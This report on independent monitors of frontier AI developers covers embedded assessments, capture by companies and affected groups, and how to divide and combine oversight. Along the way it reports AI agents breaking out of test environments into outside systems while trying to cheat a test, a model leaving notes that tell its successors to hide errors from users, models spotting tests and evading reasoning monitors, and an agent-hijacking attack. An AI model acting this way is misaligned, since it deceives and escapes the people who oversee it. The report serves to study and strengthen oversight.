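# Specialised non-governmental monitors of frontier AI developers, and their capture by affected groups

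## Who monitors frontier AI developers, and what capture means

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few dozen private organisations around the world check parts of what those companies do. Most of these organisations are non-profits, and many specialise in a single subject. They test models for dangerous abilities, investigate accidents, review safety procedures and grade the companies against one another. They need a company's permission to see anything that isn't public. At the end of September 2026, no law required an AI company to submit to outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

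Such an organisation therefore depends on the company for access, on donors or clients for money, and sometimes on a group with its own stake in AI for staff and standing. Any of these may try to distort what it reports, and the organisation is captured if one of them succeeds.

### The main terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A *monitor* is a non-governmental organisation that checks a developer's conduct or systems and reports what it finds. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has examined the work of both companies. Journalists and the companies mostly call such organisations evaluators, assessors or auditors.

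An *embedded monitor* works inside a developer by agreement and sees material that outsiders cannot. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it had arranged to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to review the company's own tests for deception and manipulation by its models. An *outside monitor* relies on public information, product testing, leaks or legal powers. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. One organisation can do both, as Transluce does.

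A *domain* is the one subject a specialised monitor covers. The non-profit SecureBio covers biology, where the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon.

An *affected group* is the people who gain or lose directly from how AI is developed, and the organisations that speak for them. Publishers are an example, since developers train models on published text. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the parent of the magazine Mother Jones, has sued OpenAI over copyright. Mother Jones disclosed the suit at the end of *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an attack on the terms OpenAI had given its monitors.

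### From 2024 to November 2026

In early 2024 monitors had little access. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but there was no public record of it having special access in the months that followed. Google let a few outside groups test a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for some weeks, but only by sending it questions and reading the answers. None of this access let a monitor watch a model in training or ask the staff what they had seen. That period has since ended, and most of the change came within five months of 2026.

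In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, investigate the break-in. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site over three visits.

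In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the break-in and AI's growing part in building its own successors as his two reasons for slowing AI development. His first proposal, which he committed Anthropic to at once, was to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) both during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit among the staff of some banks. The comparison is imperfect, because bank supervisors work for a regulator.

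Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The commentator Zvi dates that pledge to 12 September in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Within days, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded monitor. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to. One principle was to allow time before publication to fix any problems found, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

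The White House accord followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Nobody can enforce it in law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control:

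- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal and external reviewers

The third layer gives monitors a place in the scheme, though the signatories choose whom to work with and on what terms.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the real cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with four monitors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each covers a different part of the company's work on alignment and safeguards.

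These agreements are narrower than the September pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Zvi found a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, the job Amodei had put first. In OpenAI's favour, no law required it to admit anyone, and it and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and they look adequate against the accord's vaguer text. At the end of the month, Amodei's *We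 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation.

### The size of the sector

METR, the most prominent outside organisation checking frontier AI developers, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. According to Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ more than 11,000 people, 373 of them working full time on safety. Three of the four companies said the safety figure was too low, but none of them offered a better one. Even on that estimate, the companies' safety staff outnumber METR's full-time staff by more than seven to one.

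Monitors are raising money quickly, but far less than frontier AI developers. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and Vals AI, a for-profit monitor, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million, CNBC reported. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in a funding round in September, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. METR's six months of commitments equal about a quarter of one per cent of the amount OpenAI was seeking.

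The difference in size affects the monitors' work. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. The difference also affects negotiations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. A small monitor can still matter, as when Amodei cited METR's account of the break-in to argue for slowing down the whole industry.

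### What a monitor needs in order to matter

A monitor needs access, competence, independence, and some consequence for the faults it finds. If any one of these is missing, the other three lose most of their value.

The access a developer gives a monitor includes the time it allows for testing. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test a model called Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four and cut down what it tested. The voluntary standard that SecureBio reports against states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

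Competence is harder to judge from outside, partly because the science of evaluation is young. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems grow more complex. Evaluators also worry that models can detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. A monitor could have full access and still learn little, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

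The expertise monitors need can also make them less independent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out to NPR that people who know enough to inspect a frontier developer have usually worked with or near one. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two firms already run a joint business selling Anthropic's products to other companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded monitors should have no other significant business with the developers they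 assess.

Consequences can come from a regulator, a court, a board of directors, customers or the press. Transluce's full findings will go, without redactions, to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which can decide whether to act on them. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. California has begun to build a legal framework for private verifiers, and a bill in Congress would do so nationally.

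### What capture means

*Company capture* occurs when a monitor's findings, or its silence, come to serve the developer it checks, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the usual pressure to CNBC: an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose business. A developer may also try to buy its monitor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four November monitors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A developer can also shape an inspection before it starts by deciding which risks deserve one. In an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said the two companies appeared to be seeking to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics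 team, complained in the same story that talk of human extinction was crowding out present harms such as military use. These examples are evidence of pressure and opportunity, but they do not show that any particular monitor has given way.

*Affected-group capture* occurs when a monitor's findings or silence come to serve an affected group at the expense of the monitor's stated public purpose. A monitor that helps its own group and the public at once is not captured.

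Suppose a trade union of office workers runs a monitor of AI's effects on jobs, and the monitor's charter promises the public an accurate count of the jobs AI creates and destroys. In its first year, the monitor finds that employers using a new AI agent have cut a tenth of their clerical posts, and it publishes the figure. This helps the union's members, but it isn't capture, because it also informs the public. The next year, the monitor counts some retirements as layoffs and corrects the total after a critic notices, which is an error rather than capture. Meanwhile, the union's president uses the figures to campaign for a tax on automation. This is open advocacy, because the president speaks in the union's name and listeners can take its interests into account. In the third year, the monitor finds that small firms with no union members have used the same agent to expand, and have added more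 jobs than the members lost. Wage talks are approaching, and the monitor leaves this result out. The union has now captured the monitor, even though every figure it publishes is true.

The developer could instead capture the same monitor. If the developer paid to retrain the union's members and the monitor then stopped counting layoffs, this would benefit the developer and the union but harm office workers outside the union.

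An honest monitor's errors favour different sides over time, and the monitor corrects them when someone points them out. Captured findings favour one side and tend to stay uncorrected. Advocates also favour one side, but they admit it, whereas a captured monitor still relies on its reputation for neutrality. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases using one report, because a slanted result looks the same whether carelessness or loyalty produced it.

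*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The charge resembles affected-group capture but fits the definition badly, because effective altruists stand to lose no more from dangerous AI than anyone else. The complaint is about shared beliefs, which could still bias a monitor's choice of what to test.

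Mother Jones has a clearer stake. Its parent company is suing OpenAI and might gain if the public trusted OpenAI less. The magazine disclosed this to its readers and published its criticism under its own name. One of its main complaints was that OpenAI could approve individual members of some monitoring teams. Transluce's published terms did require OpenAI's approval of the staff who would work on site.

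## Dividing the work among specialised monitors

No monitor has the staff or knowledge to check everything a frontier developer does, so somebody has to decide which monitor checks what. At present the developer usually decides, because it controls access.

### Four ways to split the work

Developers most often split the work by domain. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 covered long unsupervised tasks, scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its makers did not intend), planning laboratory experiments, and hacking. A specialist that returns to the same subject can see change from one model to the next. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in July 2026 Apollo, which specialises in scheming, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release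 versions of the same model. A specialist can also use the same methods at different companies.

Specialists can miss faults that take two kinds of expertise to recognise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives an example from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought they were useless to attackers. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, letting the attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team included experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. A team with expertise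 only in conventional cybersecurity might well have dismissed the two flaws as harmless.

When monitors divide the work by company, one team covers many subjects at a single developer. Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access on roughly this model, according to comments gathered in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Such a team learns how the company makes decisions and whom to ask about them. It has less chance to learn whether a practice is normal elsewhere, and it may grow close to the people it is checking. The Future of Life Institute's index is compiled from outside the companies, but it grades every major developer on the same six domains, which makes them easier to compare. In July, the institute found that Anthropic led in five domains and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

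A third way to divide the work is by stage of development: training, testing before release, use inside the company, and use by the public. For years outsiders mostly saw models shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this can be too late. About two months before OpenAI disclosed it, models in training had found a way to get onto the internet without permission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's duties to the public. Splitting the work by stage puts monitors where the danger first appears, but it creates handovers, and the monitor that watched the training may never learn how the model behaved in use.

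The work also divides by function, and here the skills differ most. Testing a model is experimental science, checking a company's procedures is closer to accounting, and investigating an incident is detective work. A test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether managers acted on the result. A check of procedures may establish that the company has a rule for such cases, but not that the rule works. An investigation can explain how the rule failed, but only after someone has noticed the failure.

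METR has done all three kinds of work, at very different depths. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of one company document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the document alone and called their review relatively lightweight. A review like this takes little work and can expose bad reasoning, but the reviewers have to take the company's facts on trust. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents is far more demanding. Tom's Guide reports that investigators would read transcripts of what the AI agents did, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

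### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 mix several of these bases. All four monitors concentrate on models in training or in use inside the company.

Apollo Research has the question of covert subversion: whether a model tries to undermine the training, tests or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line. The worry has some basis. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for future versions of itself that advised them to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A team of six will spend four months on the question, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has broken it into four claims for the team to assess:

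- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

The claims complement each other. If the second turned out to be true only because models hide their intentions during tests, checking the third and fourth might reveal this. But Apollo will have limited evidence for judging the claims, because OpenAI gives it access only to agreed models and periods. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that these limits might leave Apollo unable to settle its question.

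METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results). METR may set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring overlooked. This allows a detailed investigation of one run but will reveal little about any other. OpenAI conceded in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment instead. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. There is preliminary agreement on a further METR assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, but its scope is not settled.

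Transluce will assess the quality of the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training and identify what they leave out. Poor tests would undermine every conclusion OpenAI draws from them, so this six-week review has broad implications. The follow-up planned for early 2027 would last about eight weeks and would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire will work on interpretability, the study of what a model is computing based on its internal activity instead of what it writes. It will use its own software to watch training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right as a description of the task, since Goodfire is helping to fix the product more than it is inspecting the company.

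Some of these assignments overlap. Apollo's claim about strong tests depends on the quality of such tests, which is close to Transluce's subject, and its claim about detectable reasoning is relevant to the monitoring that METR may assess later. If the monitors can compare findings, each could catch mistakes in the others' work. But Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each of them, with very different amounts of time and access, and this will make their results harder to combine.

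### What nobody took on

The largest omission is that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own stated safety practices. A monitor with that job would list the company's commitments, such as completing certain tests before a release, and compare them with the dates, results and decisions in the records of actual releases. Most of this work requires no AI research, only the right to see the records. It could reveal that a company runs excellent tests but ignores the results, which all four assessors would miss. Transluce's follow-up, if it happens, would do some of this checking.

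The embedded assessments also leave out several domains. According to Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in the same month, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks on its own scale of dangerous abilities. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. Outside OpenAI, SecureBio has tested an Astra model for biological risks, and by September 2025 CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models in the cyber and chemical-biological domains for more than a year, but nobody is embedded in the company to check how it handles the abilities it rates most dangerous.

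No one has a standing duty to investigate incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, ITPro reported. If even a fraction of the 80 were serious, the six days spent on site looking into one of them covered only a small sample.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it called this a first phase and has promised more. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Alignment during training was a sensible place to start, given what had gone wrong in July. Still, favourable findings in all four reports would not rule out broken promises, weak security or an unreported accident.

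### Judging the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made the main argument against dividing oversight this finely ten months before OpenAI's announcement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they warn of abstraction errors, in which an inspector examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model might pass every test while the company stores it so carelessly that a criminal could steal it, or while managers overrule the safety team. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the company's governance, and that a model can do harm without reaching the public.

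They want audits to cover four categories of risk:

1. Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack.
2. Unintended behaviour, where the system makes harmful errors or pursues the wrong goal.
3. Information security, including theft of a model or of users' data.
4. Emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

In each category the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. OpenAI's four assessments fall almost wholly in the category of unintended behaviour. They also mostly examine digital systems, with little on hardware or governance. The monitors almost certainly know about the wider view of auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to it, although contributors did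 not necessarily endorse all of it.

Whole-company auditing costs more than specialised auditing, and no single organisation is expert in biology, hacking, interpretability and corporate governance at once. An auditor that tried to cover everything alone might check most of it only superficially. Brundage and colleagues accept this. They allow individual audits to specialise so long as the audits together cover the whole company, and they suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. They therefore object only to specialised work that nobody combines into an assessment of the whole company.

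An audit's findings can become outdated within days if the developer changes its model or software. One proposal is to hold deep reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes fast. Every finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

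Continuous supervision goes further in this direction by assigning one company a permanent team that can keep asking questions. The best-developed version is in banking, where in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight most important American bank groups. These supervisors spend much of their time on the bank's daily, weekly or monthly reports. They also meet its managers regularly and occasionally examine one topic in depth. They start by asking whether the bank's own risk controls work, and examine the underlying data when the answers worry them. At an AI developer, continuous supervision would suit the questions that OpenAI's division left out. A team that had observed a year of release decisions would know whether the company was keeping its promises.

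Embedding monitors in a company takes a large staff and can weaken the monitors' independence. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that a team of that size reading everything an employee can read would spend most of its effort keeping up. Krell sells security services, but the comparison with banking supports his point, since a bank team is two or three times as large. People who work beside a company's staff for years also tend to adopt its outlook. Supervisors with wide discretion are more exposed to this than inspectors who apply a fixed test and leave.

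A sensible arrangement would therefore use both. Specialists should test models, because testing depends most on deep knowledge and the same test can serve several companies. A small permanent team should check commitments and follow decisions through, because that work depends more on knowing the company. If the two reported separately, the developer would also find it harder to win over both.

### Building a coverage table

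Anyone judging such an arrangement can start with a table that has domains as rows and functions as columns. The table below is for an imaginary developer with five monitors: a biology lab, a cybersecurity firm, two alignment labs and a charity run by parents.

| Domain | Testing models | Checking procedures | Investigating incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Biology lab | Nobody | Nobody |
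| Cyber misuse | Cyber firm | Cyber firm | Cyber firm |
| Deception by models | Alignment labs A and B | Nobody | Alignment lab A |
| Theft of models or data | Does not apply | Cyber firm | Nobody |
| Child safety | Parents' charity | Nobody | Parents' charity |
| Company-wide commitments | Does not apply | Nobody | Nobody |

Seven of the sixteen cells that need a monitor have none. The testing column has no gaps, so the developer could truthfully announce that outsiders test its models in every domain where testing applies. Four of the gaps are under procedures, and the other three are in the remaining column. The row for company-wide commitments is empty, much as it was in OpenAI's plan.

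Some missing checks are more urgent than others. If the developer rates its newest model as highly dangerous in biology, the check on its biological safeguards probably comes first. With few monitors available, a planner should rank the missing checks by the harm an undetected fault could cause and accept that some will have to wait.

A monitor's name in a cell can also mislead, so it should come with a note of what the monitor examined, how deeply and when. Without the note, a six-day visit would look the same as a six-month investigation. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues would put METR in the procedures column for Anthropic, but it covered only one section of one report. METR's new work at OpenAI, which is limited to one training run, would go under testing for deception.

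The monitors' work overlaps only in the testing of deception, where two names share a cell. Cells with one name deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The parents' charity is alone in the child-safety row, so if it made an error, or left out a finding that embarrassed its members, no other monitor would be in a position to notice. The same is true of the cyber firm, which is alone in four cells and might hope to sell the developer other services.

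The table cannot show risks that cross from one row to another. A way to find them is to list the steps of a real or invented incident in order, place each step in a cell, and ask who would have told whom. The Hugging Face break-in makes a good exercise. According to Not For Private Gain, models found a way out to the internet during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed agents from supposedly separate test environments communicating with one another. Later, models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into at least one other company.

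In the imaginary developer's table, the hole in the training environment would fall to the cyber firm and the secret messages to the alignment labs. No monitor would cover the decision to carry on after staff had noticed the messages, because it belongs in the empty row at the bottom. The cyber firm might report the hole as a minor fault in a test system, and an alignment lab might report the messages as an interesting habit. Each would have done its job, but the danger lay in the combination, which only someone who had read both reports could see. If each monitor's contract forbids it to share what it learns, nobody will read both. A planner should look for this problem wherever two successive steps belong to different monitors, and should settle in advance how one will warn the other.

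### What a second monitor adds

Overlap between monitors costs money, and whether it is worth paying for depends on how differently they work. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer's work contains 100 faults and each of two monitors catches 60 of them. If the monitors are independent, so that a fault missed by one is no harder than average for the other to catch, the second catches 60% of the 40 faults the first missed, or 24, and together they catch 84.

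Now suppose that 30 of the 100 faults are invisible to both monitors. Each monitor still catches 60, but all of these come from the 70 visible faults, so each catches six in every seven faults it can see. The first misses ten visible faults, and the second catches between eight and nine of those, compared with the 24 it added before. Together they catch about 69% of all faults. In general, if each monitor catches a share *p* of all faults and a share *h* is invisible to both, the two together catch a share (1 − *h*) × [1 − (1 − *p*/(1 − *h*))²].

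Adding another monitor helps little if it shares the others' blind spot. A third would raise the share of faults caught from 84% to about 94% if the monitors missed faults independently, but only from about 69% to just under 70% if they all had the same blind spot. A third monitor that used a different method and caught half of the faults in that blind spot would add 15 points, even if it caught nothing else.

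Comparing the monitors' lists will not expose the blind spot, and may even hide it. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both. The same method can estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the lengths of two monitors' lists and dividing by the number of faults on both. If each monitor finds 60 of 100 faults independently, they would have 36 in common, which gives the correct total of 100. With the shared blind spot, they would have about 51 in common, which gives a total of 70. Having found 69 faults between them, they would conclude that they had found nearly all of them, when 31 remained.

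AI developers have good reason to expect monitors to share blind spots, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Zvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would have guessed. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. But a monitor that relies on staged tests may overestimate or underestimate the rate of misbehaviour, and a second monitor with similar tests may well make the same mistake.

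OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. The same principle of using different methods applies to choosing monitors. Of the four November assessors, Goodfire differs most in method, because it examines a model's internal activity and depends less on what the model writes. It may therefore be the most likely to find what the others can't, so it is a pity that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. For faults in the company rather than in the model, different methods might mean interviews, internal records or complaints from users. Monitors from affected groups could also help, since a parents' organisation may hear about harm to children that no laboratory test would reveal.

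### Who should own the gaps

Specialists have little reason to fill the blanks in a coverage table, since each has agreed to do something else. The developer also has little reason to fill them, and has a reason to leave some of them blank. Someone else has to keep the table and take responsibility for its gaps. Three candidates are plausible, each suited to different gaps.

A lead monitor would monitor the whole company. It would check commitments itself, maintain and publish the coverage table, and bring in specialists where it lacked expertise, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest with subcontracting. It could start immediately, without any new law. The danger is that the whole arrangement then depends on one organisation. If the developer picks the lead monitor, it may pick a lenient one, and a captured lead could steer every specialist away from problems. The specialists should therefore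 keep the right to publish their own findings and report gaps without the lead's permission.

A shared incident desk would receive reports of accidents and near misses from all the developers and all their monitors. It would be well suited to handling risks that cross domains and spotting patterns that no single company would recognise. METR already does some of this informally. Since its work on the Hugging Face break-in, it has been looking into Anthropic's incidents as well, and its president described patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

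The desk would need to be separate from the monitors that do the testing, because testers have accidents too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of the partners' own cybersecurity tests. Some such tests deliberately weaken a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. An organisation should not lead the inquiry into an accident in its own test, and METR or any other testing body that ran the desk would eventually face that conflict.

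Of the three, only a public body can use compulsion, so it should take responsibility for gaps that persist because the developer refuses access or because nobody will pay. Illinois has taken a step towards this with SB 315. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This could create a legal responsibility for checking whether a company keeps its commitments, which has been neglected, at least for the commitments the law covers. However, the developer will still choose the auditor.

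Until then, a lead monitor is the best available choice to cover the commitments gap, and OpenAI could appoint one in its next phase without waiting for anyone else. The incident desk needs several developers to agree, and they have some reason to, since one company's near miss may be another's break-in a month later. A public body should keep a list of the cells that still have no monitor. Affected groups might volunteer for some of them when nobody else will, and a planner who accepts should try to find a second monitor for the same cell.

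## How monitors drawn from affected groups come to serve those groups

An affected group that volunteers to monitor a frontier developer has an advantage over a hired inspector, because its own members suffer if the inspection is careless. That same stake can also bias the monitor's reports.

### The case for choosing them

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that official inspectors go easy on companies partly because they want a working life without constant conflict. A monitor whose child has come to harm through a chatbot has a strong reason to put up with that conflict.

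People who live with a problem also know things about it that visitors miss. In one of the book's examples, a nursing home's food reaches residents cold. A government inspector may agree on a remedy with the owner but returns only once a year, while the residents eat there every day. The bedridden president of one American residents' council said, "A lot of things you have to live it in order to see it." Affected people can also far outnumber inspectors. When Ayres, a law professor, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, were writing, the Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. Parents and office workers can likewise see what an AI product does in daily use. They have no such advantage in judging how a developer trained it, so the case for choosing them as monitors is strongest where the harm shows up in ordinary life.

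Affected groups also have a claim to take part in decisions about the risks they bear, whether or not their presence improves the result.

A group may still use its position badly, or not use it at all. In American workplaces, joint safety committees of managers and workers solved most problems quickly and without argument. But in serious disputes, managers sometimes announced the decision and the workers gave way.

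### How the group's interests reach the findings

A group usually staffs its monitor from its own ranks because its members have the relevant knowledge. These recruits share the group's view of who is to blame, and many expect to return to the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when many of their inspectors came from the regulated industry and when the same inspectors dealt repeatedly with the same companies. They point out that such ties encourage both honest cooperation and capture. The study covered ties to companies, but friendship and career prospects presumably have much the same effect when the ties are to a union or a publishers' association.

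Campaigning groups may also attract people who enjoy conflict. A union leader can sometimes win more votes by fighting and losing than by quietly settling, and some activists treat a campaign as the first step in a political career. A monitor run by such people may benefit its leaders without helping its members.

A group that can cut off a monitor's funding or dismiss its director rarely needs to give orders to influence it. An environmental group that attracts donations through conflict may lose them if it becomes conciliatory, so its staff have a reason to keep finding fault. A monitor funded by a single trade association would instead face pressure to be conciliatory once the association began negotiating a licence fee with the developer.

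A monitor's choice of which faults to look for can slant its work even when everything it reports is true. Suppose residents near a data centre monitor its noise, and the company responds by moving its generators to the far side of the site, beside a town that has no monitor. The residents' next report shows a large improvement, and every measurement in it is correct, but the noise is now as bad for the town as it was for the residents.

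A group's interests can affect its monitor's judgement even more when the evidence is uncertain. How sure a monitor should be before it reports a fault depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is. If *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed fault, it should report once the probability of a real fault exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). A monitor that thinks the two mistakes equally bad will report at 50%. Parents who think a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm will report at 10%, and workers whose jobs depend on the developer, and who think a false alarm four times as bad as a missed fault, will wait for 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but three honest monitors could similarly read the same file, put the chance of a fault at 30%, and disagree about whether to report it.

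Unlike some other forms of capture, trading a complaint for a concession requires a deliberate decision. The monitor finds a real fault, and the developer offers the affected group something it wants, such as a licence payment or a retraining fund, if the monitor drops the complaint. The concession may well cost the developer less than repairing the fault. The public loses the benefit of the complaint and probably never learns that there was one.

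Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that unions and activists can capture regulation, as companies can, but they count it as capture only if the interest group intended the result and acted to bring it about. Drift through recruitment or habit often would not meet that standard, though trading usually would. The strict test is right for accusing a group of capture, but it matters less for designing an arrangement, because the public is just as badly off when a finding is lost by accident.

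### Why small groups with large stakes get their way

A group's interests would do less damage if the public pushed back, but it seldom does. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in work from the 1960s, and he summarised the argument in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). When a benefit goes to many people, each of them receives it whether or not they helped to win it, and no one person's effort makes much difference, so most of them do nothing.

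Suppose a monitor's slanted finding costs ten million people $1 each and earns the 2,000 members of a group $2,000 each. The public loses $10 million and the group gains $4 million, so the finding does net harm. But hardly anybody will spend an evening fighting over $1, while each member of the group has reason to spend several evenings fighting for $2,000.

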